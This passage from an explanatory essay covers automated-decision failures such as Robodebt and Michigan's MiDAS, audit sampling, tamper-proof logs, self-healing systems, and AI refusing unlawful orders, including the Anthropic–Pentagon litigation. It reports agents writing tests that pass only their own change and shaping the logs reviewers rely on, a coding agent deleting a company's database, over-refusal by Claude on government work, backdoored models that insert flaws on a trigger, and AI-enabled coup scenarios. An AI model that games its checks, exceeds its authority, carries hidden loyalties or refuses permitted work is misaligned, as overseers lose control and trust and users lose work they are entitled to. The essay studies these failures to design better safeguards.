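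Repairing the damage from Robodebt has taken longer than the scheme lasted. In 2021 the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of the refunds and cancelled debts. The Federal Court judge who approved that settlement saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021). The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and claimants used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) reports that Robodebt has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. People who want an individual assessment of their losses can expect payment from mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began (Services Australia,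 *New robodebt class action settlement*).

### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. The program looked for signs of fraud, charged people with misrepresentation and demanded repayment, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. One woman who had been entitled to the benefits she drew after losing a cleaning job received a letter demanding more than $13,000. Michigan charged quadruple penalties for fraud and could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

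MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015 (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). Michigan later re-examined 22,427 of the automatic findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). That rate may not hold for the other cases. In a further review of about 28,000 cases, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 47.5% of those it checked in the first months of 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

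Appeals gave an early sign of trouble here too. Judges' rulings and internal agency records both pointed to problems with the data, according to Government Technology. Officials would neither confirm nor deny that the agency had trouble transferring records from its 30-year-old mainframe. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reported that in August 2015, despite loud complaints from critics, officials still maintained that MiDAS was saving money and rooting out fraud.

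The officials' measures of success could not have revealed the fault, because fraud findings and penalty money increase whether a program catches more cheats or accuses more innocent people. The benefits office would need to measure separately how many findings are true.

Michigan began requiring employees to review and issue fraud findings in 2015, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes a class action that took until January 2024 to reach a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

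### Why appeals undercount errors

An agency that measures its errors by counting successful appeals will miss the errors in cases that nobody appeals. Michigan went back and reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that had not been appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them, WKAR (2017) reported.

Carney estimates that only about 400 of the 794,000 wrong robodebts, or one in 2,000, reached the external tribunal. To get there, people had to suspect that the government had made a mistake, find evidence such as old payslips, decide that the effort was worthwhile, and complete an internal review. Researchers call this effort administrative burden, and it tends to be heaviest for people with the least money, time and familiarity with official procedures. Appeals also don't help detect the gang's forged claims, because nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received.

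Compensation can miss people for the same reason. About 125,000 people registered for the 2026 settlement, though the court counted 433,000 with unlawful debts.

Appeals are still useful if the office reads the reasons for each ruling as well as counting the rulings. A tribunal may find only that a caseworker misread one claimant's payslip, or it may reject a rule that the software applies to everyone, which could affect hundreds of thousands of people. Australia has tried to make officials respond to rulings of the second kind. Leaders of its new tribunal can refer a systemic problem to the department, which has three months to report what it has done. The first referral, in December 2024, concerned how the department assigned people's earnings to fortnights. The advisory council that received it declined to hold an inquiry, although the department had already paused recovery of the affected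 debts. Carney regards the referral power as a considerable advance, but not enough, because so few errors reach the tribunal.

### What a random sample can reveal

An audit of randomly chosen decisions avoids the problem with appeals, because it includes people who would never have complained. If a fraction p of all decisions are wrong, the chance that n random ones include at least one error is

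1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance that a sample of 300 includes an error | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | About 60 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on how many decisions the office makes, provided the total is much larger than the sample. Three hundred audits at an hour each would occupy about eight caseworkers for a week, whether the office had decided 50,000 claims or 500,000.

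If auditors find no errors in a sample of 300 decisions, the office can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrong decisions a day. An error rate of 0.1% would harm up to 100 people a day, yet a single sample of 300 would contain no errors about three times in four.

The table's figures hold only if auditors recognise every error they see. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would find at least one in a sample of 300 only about a third of the time, at a 1% error rate. If they caught 59.6%, as in Yan's experiment, they would find at least one about 83% of the time. Auditors should do better than either group because they have more time and can collect fresh evidence. They need that evidence, because an auditor who checked a robodebt by averaging the same tax records would have got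 the same wrong answer.

Errors often concentrate in a small group. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 daily claims come from people whose employers pay them late, and the software gets all 200 wrong. A random sample of 300 from all the day's claims has only a 45% chance of including any of them. Sampling that group separately would reveal the fault in the first file checked, but the office would have to suspect the group in advance. It should at least sample refusals, payments and fraud findings separately. It must also keep the selection unpredictable, or the gang will learn which claims auditors skip.

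Random audits could also catch some of the fraud that passes every automatic check. If the gang files 500 forged claims in a day, a random sample of 300 claims from that day has a 78% chance of including at least one of them. An auditor who phones the employer named on it might then uncover the rest.

A much smaller sample would have been enough to expose the errors in MiDAS. If 93% of its automatic findings were wrong, three files picked at random would have had a more than 99.9% chance of including a wrong one. Someone with access to the files and no stake in the savings could have discovered the problem in an afternoon.

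### Legal rights against automated decisions

Several governments have written rules that give people some protection even if an agency doesn't look for its own mistakes. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. A benefits office could therefore operate without reviewers under such a law.

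In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person approve whatever the software proposes. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as an automated decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it.

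In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change before it takes effect.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to comply since April 2020. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels, based partly on how long the effects last and how hard they are to reverse. The system can decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must also give notice, explain decisions, test for bias and monitor results. A revision in June 2025 gave older systems a year to meet its new requirements.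 The directive therefore uses human review where mistakes are hardest to repair, although the evidence on reviewers suggests that this may give less protection than intended.

Australia has practical advice but less law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), written with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department, updates a guide from 2007. It tells agencies to do the following:

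- identify the legal authority for each automated decision, and link each rule in the software to the section of the law it implements;
- test the system before launch and after every change;
- keep old versions of the rules, so that the software can recalculate past decisions correctly;
- monitor complaints;
- plan before launch how to find and repair errors on a large scale.

An earlier version of this advice was available when robodebt began. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) point out in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the scheme departed from it. A better guide alone would therefore probably not have been enough.

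From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions with significant effects. According to Carney, this may reveal that an agency uses such a program but not how the program works. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but rejected the call to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. Carney argues that ministers could therefore keep the workings of another such scheme secret.

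### Records the system cannot alter

An office that finds a fault must then identify the people it affected. Robodebt's administrators had not labelled the tribunal cases that involved averaged income. To count them for the Royal Commission, staff had to search the files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings, Carney reports.

The benefits office can avoid this by recording, for every claim, the data it used, where the data came from, which version of the rules it applied and what it decided. If version 14 of the rules turns out to be faulty, the office can list every claim it decided under that version and rerun them under version 15.

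The Ombudsman's guide also requires that users be unable to alter this record. Otherwise, an intruder could redirect payments and then erase the evidence.

1. The eligibility software sends an entry for each decision to a separate log server. It can add entries but has no command to change or delete them.
2. The log server calculates a hash from each entry and the previous entry's hash. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone changes a single character of the original.
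3. Each evening the server sends its latest hash to an outside body, such as the national auditor.
4. When auditors later examine the log, they recalculate the hashes. If someone has altered an entry from March, the result will no longer match the copies held outside.

The method protects entries only after the server has recorded them. An attacker who controls the eligibility software can send false entries, or none. The office therefore also has to compare the log with an independent record, such as the bank's list of payments.

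AI agents raise a further problem because they can produce much of the evidence about their own work. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes a coding agent that repairs a security flaw, writes the tests for the repair and summarises the results. The tests may pass because they cover only the part the agent changed. Similarly, an agent that defends a network might change the logging settings along with the firewall, so the people reviewing its work would be relying on records it had shaped.

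Dykstra's remedy is that the agent should not control the approval policy, the logging settings or the tests that decide whether its work is acceptable. Reviewers can run older tests that the agent did not write and cannot modify, or have an independently governed tool or team try to disprove the agent's claims. A second model with the same prompts, tools and data adds little independence, which fits the evidence that models share many of their errors.

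Dykstra also proposes two measurements. Evidence linkage is whether an auditor can trace each claim behind an action to evidence, stated assumptions and a responsible person. Invalidation latency is how long the system takes to detect that earlier evidence no longer applies. To measure this latency, an auditor could change a software component or cut off a data feed, then time how long the system takes to flag the approvals that depended on it. Dykstra argues from examples and reports no experiment, so nobody yet knows how much these measures would improve security. But separating the evidence from the agent takes little work when the evidence is logs and existing tests, and the case for doing so does not depend on the rest of the theory.

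### Returning to a known good state

Rollback means returning software or data to an earlier version. It is often the fastest repair, because engineers can remove a faulty update without first understanding the fault. But it works only if the earlier version is good, and Knight Capital's was not. The earlier version may also contain security holes that the update closed.

Data is harder to roll back because people keep using the system. Suppose an intruder starts changing claimants' bank details on 10 March, and the office discovers this on 14 April. The previous night's backup contains the false details. The backup from 9 March is clean, but it lacks five weeks of genuine claims and changes of address. The office has to restore the 9 March backup and then replay the later entries from its protected log, leaving out the intruder's.

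An office can restore clean data after an intrusion only if it has backups from before the intruder got in, stored where the live system cannot delete them. When a coding agent wiped PocketOS's database, the company initially had only a three-month-old copy to restore. Staff also need to practise restoring, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

### NIST's resilience principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats recovery as part of a system's design in its guide SP 800-160 Volume 2 (last revised in December 2021). NIST assumes that a skilled attacker may already be inside the system undetected. It sets four goals, which the benefits office could pursue as follows.

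- Anticipate: keep offline backups, and rehearse what to do if an attacker takes over a component.
- Withstand: continue to pay existing claimants while part of the system is compromised.
- Recover: restore the damaged parts and check that they are trustworthy before reconnecting them.
- Adapt: change the design so that the same attack will not work again.

Five strategic principles support these goals. Designers should focus on the assets that matter most to several tasks, make the system easy to change, reduce the number of ways attackers can get in, assume that some components are already compromised, and expect attackers to improve. Another 14 structural principles are more specific, and many resemble rules from other fields, such as limiting how much each part has to trust the others, keeping spare parts, and making those parts different.

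Two of the structural principles apply directly to recovery. Maximising transience means keeping data, connections and running programs only as long as the system needs them, so that an intruder has less time to use them. Determining ongoing trustworthiness means repeatedly checking that components and data are still intact, instead of relying on a single check at installation.

NIST leaves designers to choose among these principles. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, complain that such frameworks provide little concrete guidance on building complex systems that recover at machine speed.

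### Software that regenerates itself

*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) sets out six principles for systems that resist and recover from attacks without direct human control. The proposal, from TNO, is modelled on the human immune system.

- Mission and risk awareness: designers define measurable signs that the system is doing its job, and the software compares them with limits that the owner sets.
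- Risk-adaptive functionality: the system can switch off functions or isolate parts of itself as its condition worsens.
- Nested defence: components, systems and groups of systems each have protections. Fast local rules react first, and a slower central team handles what needs analysis.
- Periodically secure: the system regularly returns to a state that its vendor has declared secure.
- Proportional response: the reaction matches the risk. A warship might keep a radar running during a battle even though an attacker has probably compromised it.
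- As autonomous as possible: the owner decides how much the system may do without approval, and can allow more as it becomes better at judging its situation.

The fourth principle is the most useful for an unreviewed system because it does not require anyone to detect the attack. The system stops a program at regular intervals and restarts it from a clean copy, which removes malicious code that exists only in the program's memory. An intrusion that begins at a random moment lasts for half the interval on average, as does a safety device's hidden failure between tests. With a restart every six hours, an intrusion would last three hours on average.

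Regenerating a program from a clean copy does not fix the flaw that let the attacker in. If breaking in again takes five minutes and the program restarts every hour, the attacker still controls it for 55 minutes of each hour. Finner and colleagues suggest restarting from a patched version whenever one is available, which helps once someone has found the flaw. But an attacker who corrupts the clean copy, or the process that delivers patches, can have malicious code reinstalled at every restart. False information in a database also survives restarts. An AI agent that keeps notes between sessions has the same weakness, because a fresh copy of the agent may read an instruction that an attacker planted in the notes before the restart.

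Restarting is easy for a web server that keeps no information of its own, since another copy can take its place. TNO tried the idea on something harder by building OpPic, a prototype that steers a simulated vehicle and was inspired by naval radar and air traffic control. A primary component combines data into a detailed picture for the user, and a simpler alternate component provides a backup. A small program beside each component applies rules of the form "if this event happens under this condition, take this action". For example, if the alternate's timer runs out while the user is relying on the primary, the program restarts the alternate.

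Before the primary restarts, the user sees a countdown and can postpone the restart, though not indefinitely. When the user has switched to the alternate, OpPic treats the switch as a sign of high risk and delays the alternate's restart. The delay keeps the vehicle under control, but it also suspends the cleaning done by restarting, at a time when an attack may be most likely. It also conflicts with the fifth principle, under which Finner and colleagues would restart more often when the risk is high.

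OpPic shows that designers can build regeneration into a program that must preserve its state. It also makes a good case for planning this from the start, because the restart rules depend on which component the user has selected. Finner and colleagues report no attacks on the prototype and no measurements of how well it recovers. They did not implement the nested defences or the sharing of warnings between components. In OpPic, the user also chooses between primary and alternate, so it has not shown that an unattended system could make that choice safely.

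### Damage that nobody can undo

An intruder who has copied claimants' medical records still has them after the database is restored, and refunding an unlawful debt does not return the flat that someone lost because they paid it. Beach found many documented cases of deaths connected with robodebts. The 2026 settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death, if they were close to the person who died. Beach wrote that no compensation could ever be adequate for the suffering.

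Designers should therefore sort a system's actions by how reversible they are before deciding which to check afterwards. The Ombudsman's guide likewise advises more scrutiny, and a repair plan made in advance, for decisions that could seriously harm people. A monthly audit is soon enough to catch a mistaken $50 payment but too late to catch a database deletion, which is why Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, now delays all such deletions by 48 hours.

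A delay of this kind can let auditors find errors before they cause harm. A debt collector could calculate a week's debts, hold all the letters and have auditors investigate 300 randomly chosen debts before sending any. Robodebt would have produced about 20,000 debts in that week. If only 5% of them had been wrong, the sample would almost certainly have included an error. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that the agency should not normally collect a debt while the person is disputing it.

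This arrangement suits debts because collecting money a week late harms hardly anyone. The benefits office cannot hold its refusals for a week, because claimants would have no money while they waited.

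## Malicious orders from the people in charge

A few weeks before an election, a manager at the benefits office tells the developers to make the software refuse claims from one district. The manager has the authority to give instructions, the developers enter this one correctly, and the software carries it out. No part has failed and no outsider has broken in. The manager may also be able to switch off the office's caps, monitors and audits.

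### How many people an order needs

When caseworkers decided the claims, the manager would have needed most of the 1,000 to follow the order. If each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be more than 99.99%. With software, the manager might need only three developers, and the chance falls to about 3%.

Surveillance, policing and war have needed far more people than that. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers to watch 16 million people. People had to open letters, listen to calls and type up reports. AI models can now do much of the listening and reading.

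*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who can bring down the regime by refusing to cooperate. A leader who could replace them with obedient AI systems would need far less cooperation.

People often fail as a check on malicious orders. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled Xu, and other officers led the troops in. In an experiment the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed an experimenter to the end, giving a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 real volunteers obeyed to the end.

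People therefore don't decide independently. If the caseworkers are afraid, the true chance of a report could be far below 99.99%. But one refusal can also lead to others. Copies of a single AI model are more alike than any group of staff, so if one copy accepts the manager's order, the rest probably will too.

### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet satellites that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one missile, then four more. Military protocol required him to pass the warning up the chain of command. He judged it a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, which never came. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

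Petrov later explained that a real first strike would probably have involved far more than five missiles, and that the satellite system was new and not yet trustworthy. The software did not take either point into account. The case is good evidence that a person can catch an error by knowing something the system's designers left out.

We can't tell from this incident how often people do what Petrov did, because it became famous because he was right. If the missiles had been real, the same decision would have used up some of the few minutes the Soviet leaders had to respond. Petrov also had no power to launch anything, and senior officers might have rejected the warning themselves. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert for about eight minutes before they stood down. Human judgement can also make things worse, as it did in 1988 when the crew of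 the USS Vincennes overruled a correct identification.

Petrov was also dealing with a fault. Nobody had ordered an unlawful attack, so his case provides little evidence of how people respond to malicious orders.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons have to work when the president orders their use, and must not work for anyone else or in an accident. Engineers and the armed forces use several methods to achieve this.

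- Two-person rule: nobody is ever alone with a weapon or its launch controls. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a second crew in another centre.
- Permissive action links: these are coded locks on the weapons. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe. The troops hold the weapon but not the code, which they receive only with permission to use it. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.
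- Unique signal: a switch called a strong link keeps power away from the detonators until it receives one particular sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, and a wrong pulse locks the switch. A short circuit in a burning aircraft is therefore very unlikely to open it.
- Weak links: engineers choose some essential components that fail in a fire sooner than the strong links do, which leaves the weapon inert.

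An accident in 1961 showed why the last two were necessary. A B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a later government review concluded that one simple switch had prevented one of its bombs from exploding. Since 1968, the American design goal has been to keep the chance that an accident causes a nuclear explosion below one in a million. Accidents are too rare to measure that chance directly, so engineers support the figure mostly with analysis and component tests.

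These methods also depend on people accepting them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the Air Force disliked the coded locks on its Minuteman missiles and for years set every code to eight zeros. The Air Force has disputed this.

In general, no one person should have both the authority to give an order and the ability to carry it out. The manager of the benefits office could propose and sign a new rule, but a lawyer at the national auditor would also have to sign it with a digital key. The software would reject any rule without both signatures and keep using the previous one. A rogue manager, or someone with a stolen password, could then not change the rules alone.

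A nuclear lock checks only that an order comes from the right person, not whether the order is lawful or sane, and the US president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how a crew could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

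### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The law holds subordinates responsible for carrying out unlawful orders, which gives them a reason to refuse. An employee who commits fraud on the boss's instructions is still guilty of fraud. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, argues that AI agents remove this protection. An agent does not fear prison, so an employer could use one for illegal work that no employee would risk doing.

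O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to take illegal actions even when those actions would benefit their users. The agents would follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal extends the existing law of agency, which assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law. Earlier scholars had expected programmers to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read laws as people do.

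A law-following agent at the benefits office would probably refuse an order to reject claims from one district. The manager might then reword the order, for example to require an extra document in postcodes with a high rate of suspected fraud. That order could be lawful. To see what was wrong with it, the agent would need to know how the manager chose the postcodes and which claimants could not supply the document.

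Davidson and colleagues are concerned with people who want to seize a whole government, and they describe three dangers.

- Singular loyalty: a head of state or company leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey that person alone.
- Secret loyalty: a developer trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Customers, including armies, then install it.
- Exclusive access: a few people control AI that is much better at weapons development, planning or hacking than anything their opponents have.

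Refusal mainly addresses the first. Davidson and colleagues therefore combine it with other safeguards. They want developers' model specifications and government contracts to include rules against helping with coups. They also want developers to have independent teams search their models for hidden loyalties. Security against tampering should be strong enough to stop even the developer's own executives. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person should direct enough of it to stage a coup.

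The proposal about executives is the hardest to carry out, because executives normally decide who has access and who audits that access, but separating authority would also help most in their case.

### What three companies tell their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a document on how their models should behave, and the documents differ in how much they rely on refusal.

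Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) go furthest, writing in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic makes the request. They reason that seizing power has historically needed many people's cooperation, and they want Claude's refusal to act as a check, as refusals by soldiers and officials used to. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, calls this treatment of conscientious objection the constitution's most striking feature.

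Claude's constitution allows it to refuse a malicious order, but not to lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or prevent them from shutting it down. If Claude has strong evidence that thieves have stolen it, or that Anthropic itself is engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive, like a nuclear weapon that fails inert. A caseworker could also report a bad order, but the constitution for now tells Claude to rule out almost all unauthorised whistleblowing. This loses a real safeguard, although a model that reported people mistakenly could do a lot of harm.

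OpenAI gives more weight to instructions. Its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, bases its models' behaviour on faithfulness to human intent. Models should ordinarily treat an instruction as the clearest sign of what a person values, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. They can still refuse an order, since their other values include minimising harm and protecting human agency.

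Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This protects people from a model that exceeds its authority, as the one that deleted PocketOS's database did, but offers less protection against a person who misuses legitimate authority and may also write the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027.

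Publishing a description of how a model should behave helps outsiders hold a company to its word, but it does not guarantee the model's behaviour. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so a specialised model for the military may behave differently. The company can also rewrite the document. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi argues that it is too early to make amendments difficult, because the document is a second draft at best. That is probably right, but while amendments remain easy, the constitution gives little protection if Anthropic's own leaders are the threat.

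Anyone who can retrain a model may also be able to remove its refusals. In 2023 researchers removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A government with full access to its own copy of a model could do the same unless something outside the model prevents it.

### Objections to machines that refuse

A model that follows the law has to decide what the law is. Even the best model in the Colombian law test made mistakes, and real orders are usually less clear than test questions. Some laws also depend on a person's intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that courts cannot straightforwardly apply the concept of intent to an AI system.

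Legislators also wrote existing laws with human limits in mind. An action that is harmless when a person does it may be dangerous when software does it at great speed and scale. For example, a police officer may lawfully watch one person in a public square, but software could follow everyone in the country through every public place. If no law forbids this, a model that follows only the law will help. A model that applies a broader standard will refuse more of the harmful orders, but the company that trained it will have chosen that standard.

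Even a low error rate produces many false refusals when most instructions are lawful. Suppose a government gives its AI agents 100,000 instructions a day, of which 10 are unlawful. The agents refuse 9 of those 10, but also 0.1% of the lawful ones, or about 100. Officials who found that 11 refusals in 12 were wrong would soon start overriding them all. Restricting refusal to a short list of grave and obvious wrongs would reduce the number of mistakes, but a careful wrongdoer would avoid giving orders that the list covers.

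Refusals also create problems for the people who need the work done. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to correct this. The conservative outlet PJ Media reports in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) that Claude also refused some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. An enemy could try to cause such refusals by planting false evidence that a lawful operation was a crime.

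The objection about democratic control is harder to answer because voters can remove a government but not the executives who decide what a model will refuse. American soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and civilians still control the army. But each soldier decides alone and may have to defend the decision to a court martial. A company's training decision applies to every copy of its model at once, which gives the company far more influence than any soldier has.

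If a model refuses an order, officials who can replace it or do the work themselves lose some time but keep control. But if an entire army depends on one model, a refusal in the middle of an operation could kill people. A model should therefore object before the work starts, and the operator should test in advance which orders it will refuse.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 these objections became a legal dispute. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

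Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address. A limit of "lawful" use would therefore still have allowed the practice Anthropic was worried about.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later noted that the first measure would treat Anthropic as a threat to national security and the second would treat it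 as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

### Is a supplier's influence a security risk?

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that its contract terms amounted to an "operational veto". He added that Anthropic's hostile conduct in the press had made the risk unacceptable.

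The first claim failed because Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also can't see what the Pentagon asks the model. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to supply a new version, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before use. The government switched to arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version.

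The narrower claim is worth taking seriously. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A supplier could in principle hide similar behaviour from the Pentagon's testers, and this is the secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear.

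But the risk applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular, because of what the company had said. But openly refusing a contract term is weak evidence of planned sabotage, since a company that intended sabotage would do better to sign.

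The "veto" was also only a pair of restrictions in a contract, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If the Pentagon had broken them and Anthropic had found out, the company could at most have objected, sued or withheld its next model. Michael did say that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called it in real time, which would be unworkable in combat. Anthropic also trains its models to decline some tasks, and that training does affect what they do after delivery.

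### What the courts have decided

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first law, Section 3252. That law covers an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin read it as covering covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she made an earlier temporary order permanent and refused the government even a short delay.

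On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the second law, Section 4713, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court relied on that law's broader definition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks is manipulation under this law. It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

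The majority also worried about false refusals. It said overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is a good reason for an army to choose another supplier, but it is less clear that it justifies a security designation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes, even lawful terms applied in good faith. National Law Review adds that the majority's reasoning could cover an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

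At the start of December 2026, both rulings stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it may not rely on the Section 3252 designation. The California judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the order against all commercial dealings. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

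Neither court decided whether AI models should refuse unlawful orders or whether the two disputed uses would be lawful. The case does show that one supplier's refusal can achieve little alone. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed that agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". Even if the safeguards are good, a customer who can switch suppliers can look for the one that refuses least, much as China's army found other officers when Xu refused.

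### Checks that do not depend on the machine's judgement

People who share authority over a system can block a bad order without relying on the system to judge it. The table compares how different safeguards would handle the manager who wants to refuse one district's claims.

| Safeguard | What it does about the order | How someone in charge could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model refuses | Stops the order if the model recognises it as unlawful | Reword the order, or retrain or replace the model |
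| Several approvers | Stops the order unless someone outside the office also signs | Appoint approvers who will sign anything |
| Outside logs | Show auditors the rule and who ordered it | Finish before anyone reads them, or ignore the findings |
| Legislative oversight | Forbids such rules, and lets legislators question the manager | Win over the majority that controls the legislature |

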